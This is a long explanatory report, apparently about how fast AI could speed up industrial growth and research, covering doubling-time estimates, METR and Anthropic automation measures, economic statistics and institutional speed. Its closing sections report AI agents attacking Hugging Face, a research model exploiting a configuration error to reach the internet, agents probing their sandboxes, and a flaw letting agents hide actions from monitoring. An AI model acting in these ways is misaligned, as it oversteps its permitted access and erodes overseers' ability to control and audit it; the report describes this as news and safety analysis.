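Binder's calculation is more detailed. He looks for the mix of industries that could grow fastest if they reinvested everything they made, a problem the mathematician John von Neumann solved. *The AI Industrial Explosion* keeps today's production methods and adds one obstacle at a time. The table assumes that factories run day and night, with normal stops for maintenance.

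| What the calculation includes | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Free labour | 10 months |
| The cost of robots and computers | 11 months |
| Dearer mining and energy | 12 months |
| Construction and delivery delays | 14 months |
| People consuming part of the output | 26 months |

The existing economy could not start growing at this pace, because it has too many shops and offices and too few machine-tool makers. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) projects that electricity generation will take about four years to double and two more to double again.

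Binder counts physical output because prices would lose much of their meaning when machines make nearly everything. An Econlib reader had joked that AI systems could triple the economy every day by selling one another poetry.

These results are estimates of how fast a fully automated economy could grow, and they leave open whether machines will ever do all the physical work. The person who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), thought the analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

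### Why delays come to set the pace

Different production methods could shorten the doubling time to between four and eight months, according to the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Factories without people need no offices. In an economy that doubles every year, building a machine to last 30 years wastes material, because the machine is a tiny part of the economy's machinery for almost all of its working life. Some old methods would also become attractive again. A 1947 steel mill needed more workers than a modern one but less machinery per ton of steel, which is a good trade-off if robot labour is cheap.

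Such improvements run into the time that construction takes. Suppose that capital K makes new capital at a rate a, and that each new piece takes L years to come into use. Then

dK/dt = a × K(t − L),

and steady growth at a rate g has to satisfy

g = a × e^(−gL).

If capital produces twice its own value in new capital each year, with no construction delay, it doubles in about four months. If construction takes half a year, the doubling time rises to seven months. Making the machines ten times as productive would then cut it only to 2.4 months, compared with 13 days if there were no delay. More productive machines therefore speed up growth less and less unless construction also gets faster.

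### Flies, algae and thin solar sheets

To estimate how fast machines might eventually multiply, Davidson and Hadshar compare them to animals. A fruit fly grows from egg to adult in seven days, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. At those rates, one pair becomes 202 flies in eight days, which means the population doubles every 1.2 days. Rats, which they consider a more conservative comparison, can double in about six weeks.

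A fly has a much easier task than an industrial economy. Its food contains sugars and proteins that other organisms have already made, and it turns them into more flies inside one small body. Industry starts with ore, rock and crude oil, and about 400 American industries divide the work of turning them into finished machines. A fly also makes only flies, while an economy has to make furnaces, ships and computers. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that flies are weak and that nobody can give them instructions. One commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* suggested growing large amounts of living material in fly-like creatures and then merging it into big working bodies, as a caterpillar's tissue becomes a butterfly, but no one knows how to do that.

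Algae are a fairer comparison, because they live on sunlight, air and dissolved minerals. The fastest-growing species double every couple of hours in good conditions. But Binder points out that algae cannot generate electricity, hold up a large structure or send energy over long distances.

Organisms multiply quickly partly because they are small. An engineer who commented on Binder's third post had designed a machine shop that could copy itself in about a year at normal size. He estimated that it would take about five weeks with everything at one-fifth of the size, shorter-lived equipment and work around the clock. He argued that most industrial processes speed up as they shrink, though ovens and electric motors do not. The small shops could later build a full-sized economy. This is one person's rough estimate, and Binder's tables contain nothing similar to check it against.

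For his own fast design, Binder chose energy, because no economy can double faster than its power supply. Today's solar panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, and much of that energy goes into materials that keep them working for 25 years. He designed a plastic sheet, about a tenth of a millimetre thick, that lasts one year. With batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the system would generate the energy used to make it in about ten days. With the factories and delays included, the shortest possible doubling time is 16 days.

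That figure is a limit set by energy alone. Vehicles, robots and chips need longer supply chains, and Binder thinks they could slow growth more. The design also depends on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale. Still, the design makes doubling within weeks an engineering question, and it is better evidence than the flies because industry would need every part of it.

### Conversion in the 1940s

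The Second World War provides the best record of how fast factories can change what they make. In a report for Epoch AI, *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) compare the growth of wartime production before and after demand surged.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
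| American tanks | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 13 months |
| American synthetic rubber | none | 4.65-fold | 5 months |

Growing 2.8-fold a year for three years multiplies output by 22. Most of this wartime growth came from converting existing factories, such as car plants that switched to military vehicles, and the United States also had idle workers and plant after the Depression. A product that makes up a small part of the economy can grow this fast by taking labour, steel and buildings from everything else. The economy as a whole can't, so wartime production is a much better guide to the early years of a robot boom than to later doublings. Even under wartime urgency, building a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing took four years.

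Robots are now at a similar early stage. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. They distrust the trend because most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. Production of robotic arms, which have done useful work for decades, was about 570,000 a year and doubling every eight years.

Denain and Rivière think that if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Billions of people do physical work, and building a billion robots at 10 million a year would take a century. Their estimate leaves out the effect of robots helping to build more robots, which would matter more later on.

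### What is scarce now

The first constraint on robot production is the time it takes to build new factories. Tesla took eight months from breaking ground in Shanghai to trial production of cars. Builders in China need about six to nine months at best, while comparable projects elsewhere usually take two years or more. Converting an existing car plant takes six to ten months.

Most parts for humanoid robots are plentiful, but precision reducers are scarce. These gears turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a joint's slow, strong movement. The world's entire output would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière expect that a surge in demand could raise the supply 10- to 30-fold by 2030, since making reducers requires neither clean rooms nor the precision of chip-making.

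Chip production takes longer to expand. Digital Watch's *Memory chip shortage could last until 2030, SK chairman warns* reports that Chey Tae-won, chairman of the Korean group SK, said in 2026 that adding silicon wafer capacity takes at least four to five years. He expected memory chip supply to stay more than 20% short through 2030. In July the head of SK Hynix, the group's memory maker, predicted that the shortage would be worst in 2027, according to Yang and Li's *SK Hynix CEO sees worst memory shortage in 2027*. TweakTown's *SK Hynix CEO says that the memory crisis will continue through 2030* reports that he later saw "no clear signs" of relief and expected the shortage to last through the end of 2030.

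SK Hynix has a stake in its forecasts because it profits from high prices. A shortage also doesn't rule out rapid growth, since supply can double and still be 20% short if demand doubles too. Building time matters more, because in an economy that doubles every year, a plant that takes four years to build opens when the economy is 16 times as large as when construction began.

One reader of the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* expected advanced chips to be the main obstacle to yearly doubling. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment such an economy needs, and that the economy could make up for long building times by expanding the chip industry more. The reader answered that this depends on whether money can rapidly expand a very complex industry. The memory shortage supports the reader's view for the first few years, because demand for AI is already enormous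 and new capacity is still years away.

Some data centres under construction will use as much power as a city, according to the National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI*, and demand from data centres has helped end two decades of almost no growth in the American electricity sector.

### How many doublings sunlight allows

All of these constraints limit how fast an economy can grow. An economy with slow construction can still become very large, but it takes longer. Other constraints limit how large an economy can eventually become, and the clearest of these on Earth is sunlight.

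Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers about 1,361 watts to each square metre that faces the Sun. Earth intercepts it as a disc with a radius of 6,371 kilometres, which gives

1,361 × π × (6,371,000)² ≈ 1.74 × 10^17 watts,

or 174,000 terawatts. Davidson and Hadshar round this up to 200,000. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, so sunlight provides roughly 8,700 times present use. Since 2^13 is 8,192, that is about 13 doublings. Binder puts present use at 18 terawatts, which raises the ratio to about 9,600 and still gives 13 doublings.

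If energy use doubled every year, it would reach this limit in about 13 years. At 3% growth a year, it would take about 300 years, and at Hanson's pace of one doubling a month, just over a year. Hanson expects the fast growth mode to last only about a year.

The practical limit is lower. Binder calculates that solar panels covering all the land on Earth would supply about 6,000 terawatts, which allows only eight doublings. Nuclear power would not help much, because a planet that released far more heat than it receives from the Sun would become too hot to live on. Output could keep growing if each unit needed less energy, but every halving allows just one more doubling, and the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the theoretical minimum energy. Growth beyond these limits would mean collecting energy in space.

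Scarce materials are a softer limit. Binder's solar design would use up the known reserves of iodine at around 100 terawatts, after two or three doublings, but seawater contains more iodine, which would cost more to extract.

The limit on how large power supply can get also restricts how fast its growth can become. Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to get cheaper with experience, so that their doubling time halves after every one to five doublings. They calculate that the number of robots could eventually double within hours. But they start from fewer than 100,000 humanoids and end with 100 trillion, which gives robot makers about 30 doublings in which to learn. Power supply starts at 20 terawatts and can double at most 13 times. If its doubling time began at one year and halved after every three doublings, the thirteenth doubling would take about three weeks and all 13 would take less than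 six years. If it halved after every five, the thirteenth would take three months and all 13 about eight years.

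## What has been measured in laboratories, firms and economies so far

The effects of AI so far are much smaller than a doubling of the economy every year. Researchers have looked for them in test scores, inside the companies that build AI, in other firms and in national statistics, and have found less the further they looked from the model itself.

### What the models can do

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks the length of task that new AI systems can complete, using more than a hundred software tasks. METR compares each system's successes and failures with the time skilled people need, and fits a curve of the form

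probability of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, a system with a 50% horizon of four hours succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, so it still fails on a fifth of work well below its horizon.

In a January update, METR (2026) used a larger set of tasks to re-estimate the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had previously measured. The horizon grew from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The estimated growth rate depends on the date at which the trend line starts.

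| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

All three rates come from the same measurements, and the fastest is based on the fewest models. In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. That is at most a third of one doubling, so it hardly changes the trend. Anthropic estimates that the horizon doubles roughly every four months, close to the rate in the middle row.

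Forecasts depend on which rate is used. Going from tasks of 16 hours to tasks of 160 hours, about a working month, requires 3.3 doublings, which would take ten months at the fastest rate and 21 months at the slowest.

METR can no longer tell which rate is right. In the spring of 2026, it tested Claude Mythos Preview and put its horizon at "at least 16 hours", but it considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. Once a system solves nearly all of them, too few hard tasks are left to show where its success rate drops to half. Longer tasks would help, but someone has to pay skilled people to spend days on each one.

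The tasks are also all software tasks. Anthropic's January 2026 study of how people use Claude provides some evidence that the general pattern holds in ordinary work, since Claude's success rate fell as tasks got longer. But it doesn't show that the horizon is as long there or growing as fast.

Epoch AI builds the Epoch Capabilities Index from nearly 40 benchmarks of different difficulty, so it can still measure progress after models reach top scores on the easier ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 points and GPT-5 scores 150. One analysis by Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Its later analysis, with data to September 2026, found that the best reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had improved by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for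 other models.

Cunningham and colleagues put the gain from tenfold more computing power at about 15 points. By that measure, models have been improving as if the computing power used to train them grew 8.6-fold a year, up from about 2.5-fold for models without reasoning.

Progress therefore sped up once, at about the time companies adopted a new way of training, and has followed a straight line since. Self-sustaining acceleration would eventually bend that line upwards. The line is fitted to 13 record-setting models, most with scores uncertain by two or three points either way, so a slight bend could easily go undetected.

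### Inside the AI companies

The best-documented case is Anthropic, which has published several measures of how much Claude contributes to its own development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged (accepted into shared programs) in May, up from a low single-digit percentage in early 2025. Engineers were also merging about eight times as much code a day as before.

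Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done, assuming that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Some of his colleagues disagree. Nobody at Anthropic claims that eight times as much code means eight times as much research, and the gain depends heavily on what each line is worth. If research output rises with code output raised to the power of one third, because coding is a third of the work, then eight times as much code gives 8^(1/3), or twice as much research. But if agents write twice as many lines as people would for the same job, the extra code is equivalent to only a fourfold increase, and the gain falls to 4^(1/3), or about 1.6 times.

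More code also creates more work for the people who check it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review is the new constraint at Anthropic, which described this as an example of Amdahl's law.

In September, Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%. None of the work reached AL5.

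Anthropic estimated these shares from Slack messages and other internal records, using its own models as raters. Another company might classify the same work differently, but a rating error seems unlikely to explain the whole rise from 1% to 26% in six months. Ghaffary also reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that more than 30,000 agents were working at any one time.

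None of these figures measures speed. In the same month, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. METR then tried to measure the pace from inside the company, interviewing staff and examining data on training, computing power and unreleased models between 12 August and 29 October. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* summarises the findings, which METR reported on 5 November. On Anthropic's internal index of benchmarks, models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR gave a wider range of 1.3 to 3 to allow for other uncertainties.

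METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, and found that growth in computing power did not explain it. If so, the use of AI alone sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Anthropic's other figures are far higher.

| Measure at Anthropic | Who produced it | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up training code in a test | Anthropic | 52-fold, up from 3-fold for an earlier model |
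| Speed of own work with the newest model | Informal staff polls | Up to 12-fold |
| Code merged per engineer | Anthropic | 8-fold |
| Productivity with Claude Mythos Preview | Staff survey | 4-fold |
| Pace of model improvement | METR | 1.9-fold |

The rows have different starting points, so the exact ratios between them mean little, but their order is still informative. The 52-fold figure, which The Decoder reports, comes from one well-defined problem that a computer can score. The last row covers the whole process of making a better model, including waiting for experiments to run and deciding what to try next.

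The opinions in the middle rows also deserve less trust than the measurements. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. In an experiment in early 2025, METR let experienced programmers use AI on a random half of their tasks. The programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer when they could use it. The tools have improved a lot since then, but people may still be just as bad at judging how much time they save.

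A pace of 1.9 is roughly what we would expect from the automation index. If the 26% of work that Claude leads took people no time, and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast. To reach 1.9, the work Claude collaborates on would also have to go about 1.5 times as fast. That modest gain fits METR's finding that Anthropic's researchers still use Claude mainly as an assistant.

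Public scores offer a rough check on METR's result. In Epoch AI's data, the score of Anthropic's best model rose from 126.5 in February 2024 to 146.9 in September 2025, or 12.9 points a year. By June 2026 it had reached 162.5, a rate of 22.4 points a year and 1.7 times the earlier pace. But Anthropic released nothing better before the end of August, and counting those months lowers the ratio to 1.3. Both ratios are within METR's range. Part of the gain was catching up with OpenAI, whose best model was three points ahead in September 2025. This helps explain how Anthropic could speed up while the industry's best score kept rising at a steady rate.

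METR listed several reasons for caution. Its index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models improved. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. And Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement more than usual. In a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. He argued that the details would help others go faster, and promised a report with the company's own analysis.

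Evidence from OpenAI is thinner. The writer Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026) that the company's results on real research tasks had been flat. If he is right, OpenAI's models had improved on standard tests without yet getting better at the company's own research problems. Neither flat results on one set of tasks nor Anthropic's 52-fold gain on a single task can show whether progress has sped up across a whole company.

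### From code to products and profits

Software companies should feel the effects of AI first, because the models are strongest at coding and programmers already have the computers they need. Anthropic found that the share of projects with signs of coding agents on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, had more than doubled since late 2025. The Next Web reports that the coding agent Claude Code made 4.5% of all public commits (saved changes to a program) on the site.

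Individual programmers also produce more. A July 2026 study by He and colleagues of 802 developers found that their number of pull requests rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. A pull request is a proposed change that other people review before it becomes part of the program, so it is closer to finished work than a line of code is. Still, an agent that splits one change into two would double the count for the same work.

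Time saved has become harder to measure. METR (2026) found that many developers now run agents on several tasks at once. If a developer takes two hours over each of four tasks but does them all in the same afternoon, a study that times each task separately will miss most of the gain.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) measured AI's effect on software releases as well as on coding. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

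By Amdahl's law, if one part of a job becomes 2.8 times as fast and the whole job becomes 1.3 times as fast, that part took about 36% of the time. This is close to Narayanan's guess that writing code made up about a third of a software engineer's job. The match is encouraging but partly luck, because the 2.8 comes from the study's highest figure, a 180% increase, and a lower figure would imply a larger share. By the same arithmetic, even instant coding would raise releases by only 56% unless something else in the job changed.

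The missing downloads have at least two possible explanations. People have limited time for new programs, so more releases may compete for the same users. Or the extra software may be worth a lot to a few people. For example, if a company writes a tool for its own warehouse and never publishes it, download counts would miss nearly all of the tool's value.

AI's effect on profits is even harder to see. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consulting firm McKinsey reported that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms that saw any effect on earnings before interest and taxes stayed at 37%. The total effect may still have grown, because a firm whose gain rose from 1% to 10% counts once in both years. But if AI were moving quickly from useful trials to profitable use, that share should have risen.

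Cunningham and colleagues cite a larger survey, by Yotzov and others (2026), that found even smaller effects. Nine in ten of the more than 5,000 executives surveyed said that AI had made no difference to productivity or employment at their firms over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years, which implies that their firms would need about 0.6% less labour. The expected productivity gain amounts to less than half a percentage point of extra growth a year, which would be welcome in any rich country but is nowhere near explosive growth.

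### What reaches national statistics

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. It changed the wording of its question, so a jump between the old and new series isn't evidence that more firms adopted AI. With the wording unchanged, adoption rose from 18% to 22% of firms in eight months, according to figures cited in August 2026 by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. At that pace, half of firms would be using AI in about another four and a half years. These figures measure how many firms use AI rather than how much work they do with it, and cross-country studies of older technologies found that intensive use can lag far behind adoption.

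Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI's measured contribution to output is still small relative to what the models can do in tests. We would expect this while the gains are confined to a small part of the economy. For example, if software made up 3% of output, producing 30% more of it would give a one-time increase of 0.9% in total output.

Some of AI's value also never enters the economic accounts. In online experiments, Brynjolfsson and others (2026) asked people how much they would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots. The answers implied benefits well above the revenue of the companies that sell the chatbots. This gain in welfare doesn't fund factories or research, so it adds little to the feedback loops in the growth models. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the data needed to track AI's impact are struggling to keep pace with the technology.

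The evidence on young people's employment is the most disputed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but saw no widespread displacement. We would expect such a gap if AI does the simpler work that companies used to give new recruits, but it could also have other causes. Many of the exposed jobs are in technology companies, which hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back as interest rates rose, and hiring freezes affect young people first.

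The result also depends on which jobs count as exposed. Anthropic found that the ranking of jobs changes after accounting for how often Claude succeeds at each task and how much the task matters in the job. Data entry keyers and database architects then score high. To show that AI caused the gap, researchers would need to find that it widened in occupations where models had just improved, including some outside technology, and stayed small where models hadn't.

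### A lag or a lasting bottleneck

This shrinking effect has two possible explanations. Large gains may still be coming once firms have had time to reorganise, as factories had to before electric motors raised their productivity. Or the work that AI speeds up may never have been the main limit on output, in which case the gains will stay small however good the models get at that work. Current totals fit both explanations equally well, but some more detailed observations would distinguish between them.

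| What to watch | If the effect is only delayed | If the bottleneck lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Software releases | They rise well beyond 56% | They level off while code keeps growing |
| Firms that adopted early | Their profits pull ahead year by year | They do no better than late adopters |
| Time from finished code to release | It falls | It grows as reviewers fall behind |
| Anthropic's pace of progress | It climbs well past twofold | It settles near twofold |

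The last row may give the earliest answer. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, so writing the rest can add little more speed. If the pace keeps increasing, Claude must be taking over other parts of research, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. METR saw signs that AI's independent contributions could soon matter more. AI would also have to take over more of these other parts of research for the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues to rise from 9% to their 15% threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

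Better data would help more than better theory here. Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to publish how much of their research spending goes on running AI, and to give a better model to randomly chosen researchers to measure how much it helps. For the wider economy, they ask for records that link the tasks firms use AI for to what those firms produce. Economists could then compare firms that use the same model for the same work and see whether those that reorganised gained more.

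How long a lag remains a plausible explanation for missing profits depends on the industry. A software company has no machinery or buildings to replace, so if its early adopters still show no extra profit after several more years, a lag becomes an unconvincing explanation. The same result in a hospital or a steelworks would be only weak evidence against a lag, because equipment and buildings there take time to replace.

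## How fast laws, institutions and people adjust

Slow-changing organisations and rules may delay the effects of AI, as they did with earlier technologies. But if AI develops quickly anyway, laws and institutions may fall behind, and people will have to make important decisions with little time to think.

### A century of change in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, imagine that every discovery and political upheaval from 1925 to 2025 had happened in the ten years after 1925. People would have walked on the Moon by mid-1929, and the Second World War would have lasted about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis, which took 13 days, would have been over in 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the American deliberations, later wrote that if the group had been forced to decide within 24 hours, it would probably have chosen a much riskier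 course.

MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about technology speeding up while human deliberation doesn't. If people also thought, talked and learned ten times as fast, history would take the same course in less time. But if only technology sped up tenfold, it would be like living through the century at its normal pace while being awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Official procedures would fall behind too. In 2020, American regulators held a key meeting on Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because they had to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. If technology moved ten times as fast, ten months of progress at today's pace would happen during a month's wait.

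MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will more likely than not produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade, starting soon after it can do nearly all the thinking that research requires. They put the returns to research at about 0.31, close to the figure in the growth models, and assume that research effort normally grows by 4% a year. For technology to improve ten times as fast as it would at that growth rate, and to do so for ten years, research effort would have to jump about 21.5-fold at once and then grow by 40% a year, a total increase of about 620-fold.

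They expect far more than that. They estimate that AI's research effort is growing at least 25-fold a year, because each year models become about ten times cheaper to run and the number of chips available to run them grows 2.5-fold. In their conservative scenario, growth slows to fivefold a year after AI catches up with human researchers, which still makes a ten-million-fold increase in a decade. That is a thousand times the 10,000-fold increase they think is required after allowing for slow experiments and scarce equipment.

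If research runs out of work that can be done in parallel, progress would rise only with the logarithm of effort, a case considered in a footnote that credits Trammell. Ten million times the effort would then make progress about 13 times as fast, and the speed-up could easily be less than tenfold once we allow for ideas getting harder to find. The estimate is also an average across fields, so rapid progress in mathematics could make up for slow progress in medicine. The mix of fields matters because a century of new theorems would put much less strain on courts and parliaments than a century of new weapons.

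### Systems too fast to supervise

Sandberg describes two gaps that can open between fast machines and people. In what he calls a "cybernetic" gap, a system changes faster than its controllers can observe it and respond. In an "ethical" gap, it acts faster than people can decide what it should do.

Delays in automated trading fell from seconds around 2000 to thousandths of a second by 2010, far too fast for a human to supervise. In 2013, oil prices jumped after the Israeli military posted a tweet recalling the Yom Kippur War, which had begun 40 years earlier. Checking the tweet would have taken too long, and once prices were moving, even a trader who knew it was about a past war could lose money by trading on that knowledge.

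Exchanges close part of the control gap with circuit breakers, automatic rules that halt trading when, for example, prices fall too far. They work quickly because people wrote the rules in advance. But they respond only to dangers that somebody thought to measure, and Sandberg notes that they could miss a subtle change in how prices move together before a crisis. They also don't close the goal gap, because people still have to decide how much they value speed, stability and fairness in a market, and faster computers don't speed up that decision.

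Governments could use AI to speed up their own work. Sandberg expects this to work best for routine decisions with clear criteria. The danger is that officials come to prefer work a machine can process over slower work that needs judgement, and that citizens become subject to decisions they cannot understand.

### Institutions under pressure to speed up

Competition could determine how much human deliberation remains. In his IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson expected organisations to make decisions faster by putting fast machine minds in positions of authority, which would marginalise slow human committees and regulators. He doubted that bans would help much, because without harsh worldwide enforcement, the profits from cheap machine labour would create a huge black market. His argument is strongest where speed directly wins business, as in trading. Courts face less pressure to hurry because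 no rival can take their cases, although companies may move to countries with quicker approvals.

In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), the economist Samuel Hammond considered what very fast growth would do to institutions. He was responding to Erdil and Besiroglu, who expected explosive growth to break through regulatory obstacles and cited China's growth of about 10% a year as a precedent. Hammond replied that China had started from a much lower base. He wrote that people can survive accelerating from 0 to 60 miles an hour in a car in four seconds, but going from 60 to 600 in the same time could kill them.

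Hammond finds it hard to imagine present institutions surviving even a fraction of 30% annual growth. At that rate, an economy would nearly quadruple during a five-year dispute over a power line. Growing that fast would require overriding many of the people who can now object. Hammond concludes that forecasting explosive growth also means forecasting massive violations of property rights and a change of regime. If he is right, institutions will either keep growth well below 30% or give way to it. But he does not estimate how much growth they could withstand, and some countries might change their rules without a collapse.

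Hammond also argues that people's capacity to consume limits growth, because even the rich have only 24 hours a day to enjoy what they buy. This limit matters less in the short run, since an economy could put most of its output into factories and power stations for years before it ran short of customers.

### Sixteen months of law and four doublings

The European Union's first duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, were due to start in August 2026. An amendment that took effect six days before the deadline postponed them to December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). If time horizons double every four months, they would grow 16-fold during the 16-month delay. A 50% horizon of 16 hours would become 256 hours, more than six weeks of full-time work.

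A 16-fold longer time horizon need not bring 16 times as much social change, because the effects could stay small through several doublings and then grow quickly. Software already ranks job applications in seconds, so a longer horizon would hardly affect that task. An employer who wanted AI to run a whole recruitment would need it to succeed far more than half the time, on work very different from METR's software tasks.

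The delay could still leave lawmakers with outdated rules. Legal duties written for a program that scores job applicants may fit poorly when an AI agent also writes the advertisement, interviews the candidates and negotiates their pay.

### Pauses and waiting periods

In August 2026, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the July incident in which its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and to early evidence that its Astra model might have reached the company's critical threshold for hacking ability. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources towards safety.

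In September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October with internet access barred, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that during the pause OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and that they found previously unknown flaws. So fast machines can help narrow a control gap. But METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had separately found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

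Amodei called in September for a slower pace of development that could gain "an extra year or two". In a second essay on 30 November, he said Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes him as saying that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment (how closely its behaviour matches what people intend). According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), smaller research projects continued, and Amodei said he would extend the delay if security was still not good enough in January.

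These pauses are short relative to how fast AI is advancing. Six weeks is about a third of a four-month doubling, and almost nine such delays would add up to a year. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasts Amodei's appeals with METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in pace. At that rate, a company that stopped completely for six weeks would need less than seven weeks after restarting to reach the point where its old pace would have taken it.

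Outsiders also have to take the delay largely on trust. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when pretraining begins. In October, Anthropic had also described the delay as a risk to investors in the prospectus for its stock market listing. The post still accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

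Amodei's other measure could matter more in the long run. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research that makes later models more capable. He wants the law to make all leading companies wait 60 to 90 days, with exceptions for safety work. The effect depends on how long each generation of AI takes to build. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that each generation doubles capability, and that work on the next cannot start until the wait is over.

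| Time to build a generation | Yearly gain without a wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 16-fold | 11-fold | 4-fold |
| One month | 4,000-fold | 300-fold | 8-fold |

A fixed wait slows fast development much more than slow development. That makes it a sensible precaution against an intelligence explosion, since it would delay progress only slightly if no explosion is coming. However, the effect would be smaller than the table shows, because people and older models would keep working during the wait.

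### Whether rivalry makes the limits temporary

Voluntary limits are hard to keep when competitors are close behind. Amodei wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. Sandberg cites a model in which teams racing to build transformative AI tend to neglect safety because safety work slows them down. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects to Anthropic's strategy of setting an example for others to copy, arguing that a company cannot stay at the frontier to do this without also encouraging its rivals to race.

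The record so far is less bleak than that. OpenAI said it ended its September pause after fixing the flaws it had found, and there is no sign that a competitor forced it to restart. Hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, to be raised as safety methods improve. Slowing down may even help the companies financially. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* quotes Semafor's Reed Albergotti, who argues that each new model costs so much more than the last that a slower race would give investors a clearer path to profit. But the training pauses that had ended by early December each lasted a few weeks at most, so they are weak evidence about whether a company would hold back for a year while a rival overtook it.

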